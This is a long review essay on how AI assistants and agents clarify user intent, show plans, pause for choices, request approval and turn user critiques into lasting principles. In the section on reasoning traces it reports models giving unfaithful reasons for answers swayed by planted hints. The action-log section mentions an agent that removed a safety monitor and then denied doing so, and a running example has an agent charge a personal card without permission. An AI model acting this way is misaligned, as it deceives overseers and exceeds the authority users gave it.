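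Questioning improved predictions more than the written paragraph did in six of ten comparisons, and it did better in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to establish this for the question about bread. Participants generally found questioning less mentally demanding than writing. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, or it may come from participants like the one who forgot about .edu.

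The gains are modest, and predicting yes-or-no judgements is a narrower task than writing somebody a good speech. Still, the transcripts show why asking about a borderline case can be useful. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant had no problem with that, but then brought up revenge against the corporation, which GPT-4 hadn't mentioned, and said stealing for that reason would be wrong.

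A question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. For example, someone who asks for a TODO app because they can't program will have no opinion on which software library to use. Questions also annoy users when the model asks too many, or asks about things they have already explained.

### Restating, offering candidates and inferring

A system can restate a request as a description of what it is about to do. The user then only has to spot a mistake, which is usually easier than listing every requirement. This fails if the restatement repeats the request's vague words or leaves out the assumption that later causes trouble. The flight agent might propose a $350 fare without mentioning that it excludes a suitcase. A user in a hurry may also approve a long restatement without reading it.

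Another method is to generate several candidates and let the user choose, which helps when people can recognise what they want but struggle to describe it. Midjourney generates a set of images from one description, and the user can pick one and request variations on it. Terry and colleagues suggest that a coding assistant could write several versions of a passage and ask which is closest before continuing.

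The user's choice shows which candidate they prefer, but not why. Someone who picks the second of four portraits may like the lighting or the hat. The candidates may also share a mistake. For example, a user who wants a picture of a baseball bat might get four pictures of the animal. People can compare four images at a glance, but comparing four ten-page reports takes longer than answering a question.

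Inferring intent from context requires the least effort from the user. Copilot, for example, reads the code a programmer has already written, and any comments describing what should come next, and suggests a continuation. But the context can mislead the assistant. If the programmer is replacing an old way of handling dates, much of the surrounding code still uses the old way, and the assistant may continue it. She will probably notice and ignore the suggestion. But when an agent acts on such an inference without displaying it, the user sees only the result and may not realise that the agent guessed.

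### When to ask and when to act

Terry and colleagues think that a system can save time by acting before the user checks its interpretation, if it interprets the request correctly or if correcting the result is no more work than correcting the description. They want the user to be able to check the interpretation first when an action is costly, affects safety or can't be undone.

If the answer would make clear what the user wants, the system should ask a question when p × L > c. Here p is the probability that the system's best reading is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and c is the burden on the user of dealing with the question.

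Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model will choose the wrong tone for a short email, and that getting a new draft takes a minute. The expected loss is 18 seconds, so a question that takes half a minute to read and answer isn't worth asking. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has misunderstood the date for a nonrefundable $350 plane ticket. The expected loss is $17.50, and most people would spend ten seconds to avoid that. L is large here because the purchase is final, and if cancellation were free, it would be little more than the bother of cancelling.

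The system has to estimate these numbers, which is difficult. If it fills a gap without detecting it, it will estimate p as close to zero. L also changes considerably depending on whether the email is going to a friend or an employer, and the system may not have that information.

It often helps to divide the task. The flight agent can search without asking, because searching doesn't commit the user to anything, and ask only before it pays. It can also lower c by proposing an answer for the user to accept or correct, as it did with LaGuardia.

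### Training a model to ask

Models often answer immediately even when the inequality favours asking a question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training that rewards one response at a time, since a clarifying question doesn't solve the user's problem by itself. The formula by Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier, would reward the whole interaction, but it doesn't include a ready way to measure that reward. Wu and colleagues use simulated conversations as a substitute for that measurement.

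For each response that the model might give, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. It has a goal that the first model can't see, such as a particular article it wants written. The training program then scores the whole conversation roughly as follows:

score = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1. An LLM judge gives the rating. The reward for the original response is the average score over the simulated continuations, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely.

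Wu and colleagues compare two responses to a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One supplies code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks what the user needs. An LLM judge that rated only the helpfulness of each response rated the code higher because it looked more complete. Both responses scored zero on task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher once the reward took the next two or three turns into account.

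They applied this training to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and its accuracy in mathematics was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but in absolute terms the model gained only a few points on tasks that it still mostly failed.

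The study with real people is more encouraging. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three versions, without telling them which. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%. People using the prompted version took the longest. One of them complained that it asked "the same questions over and over", while a user of the original model complained that it just agreed with everything.

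Training also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested it on a separate set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. The original model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, and the trained model on 53%. But the trained model also asked about 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. It was better at telling the two apart, but also more inclined to ask in general. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on L and c, so a model that works well for booking flights could irritate people asking trivia questions.

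### When the details arrive one at a time

Asking the user a question is only useful if the model can combine the answer with what it already knows. Laban and Hayashi tested this by splitting 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the original version, the user gives all these facts at once and asks how long Jay will need. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts over later turns.

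GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Fifteen models tried each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, the pieces as a list in a single message, and the pieces spread over a conversation, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score on the original instructions, and its results (out of 100) show the general pattern.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
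|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Every model did worse on every task when the details came gradually, and performance fell by an average of 39% relative to the original instruction. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept about 95% of their performance, so the rewording can explain only a little of the loss.

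Laban and Hayashi had each model try each instruction ten times, so they could separate ability from luck. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score, roughly its score on a good run, and its unreliability as the difference between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In the gradual conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often do the task, but on the same instruction a good run scored about 50 points more than a bad one.

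Premature answers seem to be a major cause. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting may divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of every 20 snowballs melt. Laban and Hayashi found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier answers, even after new facts contradicted them. The models also paid too little attention to the middle of the conversation, and they wrote long replies full of assumptions that they had trouble separating from the user's requirements. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did no better, and their replies were about a third longer.

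Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on the original instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in one set of gradual conversations.

Repeating the requirements helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the details came gradually, 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier details at every turn, and 76.6 when the user restated everything once at the end. It scored 90.9 when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. The earlier wrong answers presumably cause the remaining gap, since they are still in the conversation when the final list arrives. It would make sense for users of such a model to work out the requirements in one conversation and then paste them into a new one.

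The experiment's artificial setup could bias the result in either direction. Laban and Hayashi think it understates the problem, because their simulated user always eventually supplies all the necessary information and stays on topic. But a real user who saw "three hours" might point out the mistake, while the simulated user mainly supplied the next fact. People also rarely reveal exactly one requirement per turn. But in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the problem appeared even when the information was split into only two pieces.

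It also matters that a language model played the user, as in the training of CollabLLM. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate people with different preferences, it did well on questions about articles and email addresses but poorly on whether it is ethical to steal bread. Simulated users are probably a better guide to a coding task than to a conversation about someone's values.

All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the models in use in late 2026 are far more capable. The 39% figure shouldn't be applied to these newer models, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the weakness persists in them. Greater ability alone may not have removed it, since the strongest models in the test lost about as much as the weak ones. Training models to do well over a whole conversation seems more likely to have helped.

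### What users learn, and the habits they form

Reaching agreement also requires the user to learn what the system can do. If someone asks a coding assistant for a program in a language it wasn't trained on, Terry and colleagues want it to warn the user instead of producing plausible code. Midjourney has two commands that teach users more directly. "Describe" takes an uploaded picture and returns four prompts that might describe it, and "shorten" highlights the prompt words that most influenced an image.

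In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that users' behaviour was closer to early habit than to continued improvement with practice. They analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users, recorded with the users' consent between April 2023 and May 2024. Using only the first message of each session, they separated what the user asked for from how they phrased it. In "Please write a Python program", for example, the program is the request and "please" is part of the phrasing.

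Among the 2,032 most persistent users, the number of different kinds of request grew steadily, while the number of kinds of phrasing soon levelled off. Zhu and colleagues fitted curves showing that, after i sessions, the average user had made about 0.645i + 0.898 kinds of request and used about 1.004 × log(i + 0.768) + 0.450 kinds of phrasing. After 20 sessions, that is roughly 14 kinds of request and between three and four kinds of phrasing. Users experimented with phrasing mostly in the first three to five sessions. They did not converge on a common style, so there is little sign that they were all discovering the same good technique.

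Users also tended to repeat their early phrasing. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This may be because some people were already polite before they ever used a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline, and the association remained strong. But the adjustment can't fully separate existing politeness from a habit formed in the first few sessions, and Zhu and colleagues say that their data can't support causal conclusions.

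The logs also don't record whether users got what they wanted. Someone who settles on three phrasings may have found three that work, or may equally have accepted mediocre results because a chatbot gives a plausible reply to almost any prompt, leaving little reason to try another. Users who varied their phrasing more at the start kept using the service for longer, but this could be because keen users experiment more.

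Users did depart from their habits when the model changed. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available on the same site. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their recent messages to GPT-3.5 much more than those recent messages had differed from one another. These people chose to try a new model, so they may already have been inclined to experiment.

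Zhu and colleagues suggest that chatbots show new users several ways to phrase a request, and occasionally offer an example of a more direct instruction to users who phrase very different tasks in the same indirect way. They also recognise that some habits should be left alone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, many users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well, and some missed the older model's warmth.

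## Seeing and steering how the work is done

A system can understand a request correctly and still carry it out in a way the user would have refused. For example, an agent booking a conference flight charged the user's personal card when the company account had expired. The user has to claim the money back from their employer, and may not learn of the charge until the card statement arrives. Someone who checked only the ticket would think the task had succeeded.

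### Permission for the task and for the means

Neither asking an agent for a flight nor saving a card on a booking page authorises the agent to pay with that card. Long and Chilton ask which decisions an agent may make, under whose authority, and with what responsibilities. They take this question from activity theory, which studies how people organise work through tools, rules and a division of labour.

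In Long and Chilton's view, the choice between acting and asking should depend on the limits of the agent's authority as well as on its uncertainty. The rule for clarifying questions, p × L > c, leaves out authority. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the user would rather pay by card than miss the conference, and a wrong guess would only mean filing an expense claim. The expected loss is small, so under the rule the agent should pay without asking. But the user should decide whose money pays for the flight, even if the agent can predict the answer.

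An agent doesn't need separate permission for most of the means it uses. An agent booking a flight chooses which airline site to search first and how to sort the results, and a user who had to approve every such choice might save little effort by delegating the task. It seems reasonable to let the agent choose freely when the user wouldn't care which means it picks, and to make it ask before it spends the user's money, discloses something private or acts in the user's name.

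A user can also keep allowing a workaround after the reason for it has gone. In Long and Chilton's continuation of the example, the user agrees to pay with their own card once and claim the money back. The agent proposes the card again on the next trip, the user accepts because it is convenient, and soon they are routinely lending their employer money. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent mention when the company account works again and ask whether to switch back.

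### Choosing sources, tools and models

Users can have some control before the work starts by limiting what the system may use. Terry and colleagues mention choosing which code collections an assistant may draw on, which models or paid services it may call, and whether the computation runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. Copilot, for instance, has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Users can see and change these settings, but often have little idea what difference a setting will make. Someone choosing between a fast model and a slower, more capable one may have to see the fast model's work before knowing whether it is good enough.

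*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft in which a team of AI agents browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user can list the websites that the browsing agent may visit, and the agent must ask before visiting any others. Software outside the model can enforce such a list, whereas an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it. The same approach would have prevented the card payment, because an agent with access only to the company account would have had to consult the user when that account failed.

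### Editing a plan

Magentic-UI also shows the user a plan before it acts. Each step has a title, some details in plain language and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can rewrite the steps, type a correction or ask for a new plan, and nothing runs until they accept. For example, someone who asks for a Surface laptop charger might get a plan that begins with a search on Amazon. If they know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, they can change that step. In this case the request was clear, but the user disagrees with the method.

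A plan that looks sensible at the start may need to change after the first results. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a tool for scientific researchers, users can run one step, inspect the result and then revise the remaining steps. They can also assign each step to the agent or to themselves. A researcher might let the agent search for papers, add some that it missed, and decide herself which ones matter. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave them more control than a chat-based system and was no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and found the division of steps valuable.

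People can improve a plan only if they recognise what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an agent running on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The participants worked on six everyday tasks with simulated banks, airlines and other services. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the percentage of correct results for three of the tasks and the average for all six.

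| Task | What went wrong without the user | Neither | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both into one step, so the agent skipped one | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Changing an alarm | Very little | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan | The plan was right, but the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| All six tasks | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

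Participants fixed some of the currency exchanges by editing the plan and some of the trips by correcting actions. But most participants missed both errors even when they could have fixed them, and on the alarm task, people who edited a good plan often made it worse. The overall differences were too small and inconsistent to establish that involving the user improves results. Participants involved in both stages also reported a heavier mental load.

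Seeing the plan didn't make people appropriately suspicious either. Three of the six plans had flaws, but among participants who couldn't edit the plans, no more than 21% distrusted any one of these three, apparently because the flawed plans looked plausible.

The study's plan format probably caused some of the trouble. Each main step had to correspond to exactly one action, a rule that participants had only just learned and that a better tool wouldn't impose. A current model would also write better plans than GPT-3.5 did. That wouldn't necessarily make editing more useful, since editing did most of its damage to plans that were already good, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

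### Pausing at a decision

Some choices become visible only once the work is under way. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with blind and low-vision people, who can't easily watch what an agent is doing on a web page. Four of them used a web agent for a week. It reported that it had completed 484 of their requests, but only 189 were correct. In 113 cases the agent failed. In 107 the user left out something necessary, such as a travel date, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one without mentioning the rest.

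One participant asked the agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price but different ratings, and the agent put one of them in the basket. The researchers later reviewed cases like this with the participants. In 95% of them, the participants hadn't known there was a choice, so they could hardly have interrupted the agent to make it.

Peng and colleagues therefore built Morae to pause by itself. At each step, a model looks at the request, the current page and the actions so far, writes questions about possible ambiguities and answers them. Let A = 1 if any answer reveals an open choice, and I = 1 if the agent has collected enough detail for the user to decide. Once Morae has taken any actions needed to make this check, it follows three rules:

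- If A = 0, it continues.
- If A = 1 and I = 0, it gathers more detail.
- If A = 1 and I = 1, it pauses and displays the options in a form that a screen reader can read aloud.

The second rule prevents pauses that come too early to be useful. If Morae stopped as soon as it read "cheapest sparkling water", it could only ask which flavour the user likes, without knowing which ones are cheapest.

On 128 tasks that required a pause for the user to make a choice, Morae succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent of the time. A version with only an instruction to pause when the user's preference was unclear succeeded 18.0% of the time. On another 128 tasks that required no pause, Morae succeeded 44.8% of the time and Operator 55.5%. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

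Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents. They completed an average of 5.5 with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the agent from the first study, and more of their choices with Morae matched their preferences. They also took longer with Morae, about 129 seconds compared with 87 with Operator. Pausing can't fully explain the better results, because Operator displayed its browser as a stream of images screen readers couldn't read. One participant was happy to let an agent proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested letting each user set how often it stops. Peng and colleagues propose something similar, with a lower threshold for pausing at a payment than at routine scrolling.

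### Stepping in while the system works

Users can also stop an agent themselves. Magentic-UI lists the agent's actions under each step of the plan, next to a live view of its browser. The user can pause the agent, type a correction or take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then let the agent continue. The agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck.

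Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of such help on 162 difficult questions, with a language model playing the user. The system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question, although the system asked for help on only 10% of them. Steering doesn't explain all of this gain, because the simulated user also commented on the plan and supplied the final answer itself on 18% of the questions, where the system had none.

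The researchers also had 12 people run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. Participants stepped in when the agent looked wrong or slow, and sometimes just to look around a page. One participant caught the agent using Monday's prices when it had been told to use a weekend day. The agent didn't always follow new directions, and one participant complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Several wanted to return to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, which the prototype couldn't do. Rerunning would work for a recipe search, but it wouldn't undo a pizza order that had already gone through.

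With an image generator, the user steers a process that has no recognisable steps. The research tool PromptPaint lets the user switch descriptions partway through. For example, "a harbour at dawn" could guide the first third of the process and "thick oil paint" the rest. Switching changes the computation that turns noise into a picture, but the user has to learn by trial what a switch at a given point does. Midjourney's "chaos" setting has the same weakness. It controls how much the images vary, but the interface doesn't indicate what a particular value will produce.

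### A stand-in for the real process

When people can't steer the real process, they may still be able to edit a surrogate process, as in the spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues. Suppose a teacher asks it for the average score of each class. The system works as follows:

1. A model writes code for the request, which the teacher doesn't see.
2. A program with fixed rules translates the code into plain-language steps, such as "group the rows by class" and "calculate the average of the score column".
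3. The teacher notices that absent pupils count as zero, and adds a step to leave them out.
4. The model writes new code from the edited steps.

Because the fixed translation in the second step works from the code itself, the steps it produces describe what the spreadsheet will do. If the model had described its own code instead, its description could have included a step that the code doesn't contain.

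A surrogate is simpler than the original, so it leaves things out. The steps may not include how the code handles a blank cell. The new code could also differ in places the teacher didn't change, since the model rewrites it from the description. The steps also don't show why the model counted absent pupils as zero. For a spreadsheet that hardly matters, because the teacher can correct the step and get the right averages without knowing the reason.

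### Whether the displayed process is the real one

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and products often show the user this trace or a summary of it. Terry and colleagues doubt that anyone can directly check whether the trace records how the model reached its answer, since even experts can't yet interpret the internal operations of large neural networks.

Researchers have planted hints to test indirectly whether a model's reasoning trace accurately reports what drove its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert prefers answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and an accurate trace should mention the hint. Models have often switched and then justified C on other grounds, at rates that vary with the model and the hint. Traces seem more dependable when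 a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, because the answer then depends on what it wrote. A trace can therefore reveal a mistake or a bad intention, but a trace that shows neither is only weak evidence that there was none. Whether a trace helps people check the answer is a separate question.

A plan is more closely tied to what happens next, at least in a system like Magentic-UI, which works through the accepted plan step by step. But in the Japan trip example, the plan was correct and the agent still chose the wrong itinerary. Some study participants also found that Magentic-UI ignored their changes to a plan, so the user has to compare the plan with what the agent actually did.

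An action log allows that comparison if the software that carries out the actions writes it, rather than the model. For the flight, the log would show the amount and the card charged, which the agent's message left out. A more serious example is the OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A log written by another program, which the agent couldn't edit, would still show the removal.

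The log doesn't establish the agent's reasons. A charge to the personal card looks the same whether the agent mistook it for a company card or knew whose it was. A single entry such as "ran script" can cover hundreds of file changes, and a list of actions may not show whether they worked. In the field study by Peng and colleagues, participants could read the agent's history and still often couldn't tell whether a task had succeeded. It helps to record the resulting state as well, such as the confirmation page or the contents of the basket. Several of Magentic-UI's users particularly valued its screenshots for this.

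### When people approve without reading

The most cautious arrangement is to ask the user for approval before every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this by default. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that users approved 97% of requests to run an individual command. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the rate at 93%. The figures may differ because they cover different periods or were counted differently.

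A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve commands without reading them, because most commands may deserve approval. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times in a day, and one command would delete important files. A careful user approves 199, or 99.5%, while a user who has stopped reading approves all 200 and loses the files. Neither figure measures how often people approve commands they should refuse, which we would need to know to judge their attention. Still, there is reason to expect attention to flag. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and they could see many prompts in that time.

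Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Blockchain News, summarising a study by Anthropic, reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeds 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone and step in when something seems unusual.

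On this reading, experienced users have moved from approving actions to supervising them, which may be a better use of their attention. But users who have switched off approval prompts can object only by interrupting, while newcomers can refuse the next request, so the rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of the shift to automatic approval may come from people adjusting the default to match their existing preferences.

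An alternative is to ask for approval less often and choose the moments better. Magentic-UI labels each type of action by whether the user could undo it. Scrolling never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. A mouse click could do almost anything, so a language model judges each case. Even so, half of the 12 participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Some were annoyed at having to approve a change of plan they had just asked for. Participants did want to approve payments, and a few would have accepted extra prompts to avoid missing an important one. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, so that they could tell the agent what to do instead.

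The content of a confirmation prompt matters as much as its timing. If the booking agent had asked "Book this flight for $350?", the user would probably have said yes and still paid with the wrong card. The agent needed to ask whether to use the user's personal card, because the company account had expired.

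## Turning one person's critique into a principle

Suppose the booking agent does ask about the personal card, and the user replies that they never want to pay for work travel themselves. This settles today's booking, but it will settle next month's only if the reply is saved in a suitable form. If it is saved as "don't use the personal card", the agent will also refuse to charge the user's holiday to that card.

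The reply is a critique, meaning a person's stated objection to something the system did or produced. To turn it into a principle, someone has to make it last beyond the conversation and decide which other cases it covers.

### Where corrections go

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which presents a test of long-term memory in AI assistants, points out that a model doesn't retain corrections from an earlier conversation unless something reintroduces them. Users don't always realise this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to previous sessions as if the model could still read them, including one who insisted they had already supplied a script.

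Most conversations contain no correction to save. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which about 4% contained feedback. Much of that was as brief as "wrong", which doesn't tell the model what to change. Some users presumably stayed silent because the answer was fine, but Sharma and colleagues also interviewed 16 regular users and found four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built a chat interface with six feedback aids. Twenty people tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and gave more and better feedback with the aids.

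In 2023, someone who criticised an answer from ChatGPT or Google's Bard had to repeat the criticism in the next conversation. Companies have since added several kinds of memory. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the situation in April 2025. ChatGPT could keep memories about a user. Programmers who used the AI tools Claude Code or Cursor could write lasting rules in a text file for the model to read, such as "never use apologies". The maker of Windsurf, a competing tool, had announced memories that the AI would write and update itself. By October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec assumed that a model could draw on earlier conversations.

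These features store a rule, but they don't necessarily help anyone write a good one. Claude Code had a quick command that added an instruction to the end of the file, but the user still had to word the instruction and notice whether it contradicted an earlier line. In a study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants had used saved memories or preferences in some AI tool, and only four of those eight actively managed them.

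A system can also store a correction without turning it into a rule. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes research systems from 2021 and 2022 that kept users' corrections and retrieved them for similar questions. The user then doesn't have to generalise, but the software has to recognise which later questions are similar. A principle states the generalisation in words, so a person can read it and object to it.

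### What kinds of rules people write

In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) studied how people turn a reaction into a rule. They first watched two designers and six software engineers at a large technology company write principles for chatbots of their own choice. All eight had written prompts before.

Participants still found this difficult. The chatbots' answers were mostly passable, so they had trouble imagining better ones. When they did dislike something, they had to put the reaction into words and then turn it into an instruction. For example, someone might notice that the chatbot hadn't introduced itself. A useful principle would also specify when and how it should do so, by telling it to introduce itself at the start and state what it can help with. Participants also wanted to test single principles on part of a conversation, but the early version of the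 tool only let them start again.

From this workshop and follow-up sessions, Petridis and colleagues collected 79 principles. They classified them by when they apply.

| Type of principle | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing, so it applies at every turn | "Act grumpy all the time" |
| Conditional | The whole conversation so far | Write an itinerary once the user has given all the necessary information |
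| Conditional | The user's latest message | If the user mentions last night's cuisine, recommend a different one |
| Conditional | What the chatbot is about to do | When listing suggestions, use ordinary sentences instead of bullet points |

Unconditional principles set a personality, keep the chatbot on its subject or fix the form of its replies, for instance by limiting them to 20 words. A conditional principle gives a test and then an action, like an if statement in a computer program. But the test is in ordinary language, so the model has to determine whether it has been met. For example, a rule to write an itinerary once there is enough information doesn't work well if the model treats a destination alone as enough.

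Conditional principles also differ in how many turns they take to fulfil. A restaurant chatbot can ask for the user's location in one turn. One participant wanted the host of a role-playing game to put small obstacles in the player's way and never let them succeed at the first attempt. This takes several turns, so one reply is not enough to judge whether the chatbot has followed the rule.

### From a disliked answer to a new one

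Petridis and colleagues then built ConstitutionMaker, a tool that helps with both steps of the conversion. The user names a chatbot and describes its purpose. For each reply, the software assembles a dialogue prompt from this description, the current principles and the conversation so far. The model then generates three candidate replies for the user to compare.

One participant was working on FoodBot, a chatbot for planning meals. He asked which of several pizzerias had the best thin crust, and it answered with a single name, Pizzaiolo. He disliked this answer but couldn't explain why. Under each candidate, ConstitutionMaker has buttons for kudos (praise), critique and rewrite. He chose critique, and the process went as follows:

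1. A prompt containing a few worked examples made the model suggest three reasons why the answer might be bad. He could have written his own, but picked the reason that it left out the other pizzerias.
2. A second prompt turned this reason into a principle, using the conversation to make it specific. If a user asks about a particular quality of the items on a list, the chatbot should cover every item that has it.
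3. The software added the principle to the dialogue prompt, where he could edit it.
4. The model generated new replies from the longer prompt, and these compared the crusts at each pizzeria.

Kudos works the same way, except that the model suggests reasons why a reply is good. With rewrite, the user edits the reply directly. The model explains how the two versions differ, then derives a principle from the difference. Petridis and colleagues found that the principles captured the change better when the model wrote this explanation first.

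The user can also rewind to an earlier point in the conversation, which deletes everything after it and generates new replies under the current principles. This lets the user ask the same question before and after changing the principles. Replies vary by chance, though, so one improved answer is only weak evidence that the principle works.

The pizza example also shows how much the software determines for the user. The participant had objected to one short answer, but he might equally have wanted a reason for the choice, which would have led to a different principle. The model also determined how far the principle generalised, from pizzerias to lists of any kind. He was satisfied with the new replies, but under the same rule someone who only wants a name could get a long comparison.

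### The user study

Fourteen professionals from a large technology company, all with some experience of prompting, each spent 20 minutes writing principles with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a stripped-down version. The stripped-down version still allowed rewinding, but it showed only one reply at a time and participants had to write every principle themselves. Each participant used one version for FoodBot and the other for VacationBot, a holiday planner. Petridis and colleagues balanced which version came first and which chatbot it was paired with.

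Twelve of the 14 preferred ConstitutionMaker. They rated their agreement with statements about each version from 1 to 7.

| Statement | ConstitutionMaker | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
| My principles can effectively guide the chatbot | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| It was easy to turn my feedback into principles | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| I could write principles quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| I had to work hard mentally | 3.00 | 5.21 |

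These four differences were statistically significant. Participants' ratings of a fifth statement, about being able to think of diverse principles, did not differ significantly. Participants felt they had been reasonably creative without help.

Participants wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with ConstitutionMaker and 4.42 without it. Of the 95 principles they created with the tool, 40 came from kudos, 28 from critiques and 13 from rewrites, and they wrote the other 14 by hand.

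With the stripped-down version, people mostly wrote a rule when the chatbot did something wrong. With ConstitutionMaker, they usually looked through the three replies, found the best one and praised whatever made it better. One participant had told VacationBot about her two young children and later asked for hikes around Denali. Only one of the three replies mentioned that its hikes suited young children. Seeing it made her realise what the other two lacked, and she wrote a principle about using information the user had already given.

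When praising a reply, participants nearly always chose a reason the model had suggested (37 of 40), but when criticising one, they usually wrote their own (20 of 28). They may have had clearer ideas about what was wrong than about what was right, but it is also easy to agree with a plausible compliment. The model had suggested the reasons behind 45 of the 95 principles, and the study can't distinguish reasons participants had been struggling to express from reasons they hadn't considered but found acceptable.

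The number of principles is also a poor measure of success, because the researchers encouraged participants to write at least ten per chatbot. They told participants to write only useful ones, but a target still favours the version in which writing a principle takes two clicks. The stripped-down version lacked both the extra replies and the help with wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

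Nobody independently scored whether the chatbots followed the principles. Participants thought their principles worked better with ConstitutionMaker, but they knew which version they were using. They also came from a single company, used a model from 2023 and were pretending to design a chatbot for other people. The results are good evidence that such users found the tool easier and more pleasant, but weaker evidence about someone with no prompting experience who wants a lasting change to their own assistant.

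### Too vague, too narrow or contradictory

With the stripped-down version, participants often wrote principles that were too vague. One wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" for FoodBot when he meant that it should ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan. Such principles often had no effect on the replies, which frustrated the people who wrote them.

ConstitutionMaker could supply detail missing from a user's critique. When VacationBot responded to a mention of a week in Japan with a complete seven-day itinerary, a participant complained that it hadn't considered the user's interests. The software turned this complaint into an instruction to ask about interests before providing an itinerary, which was what she had in mind.

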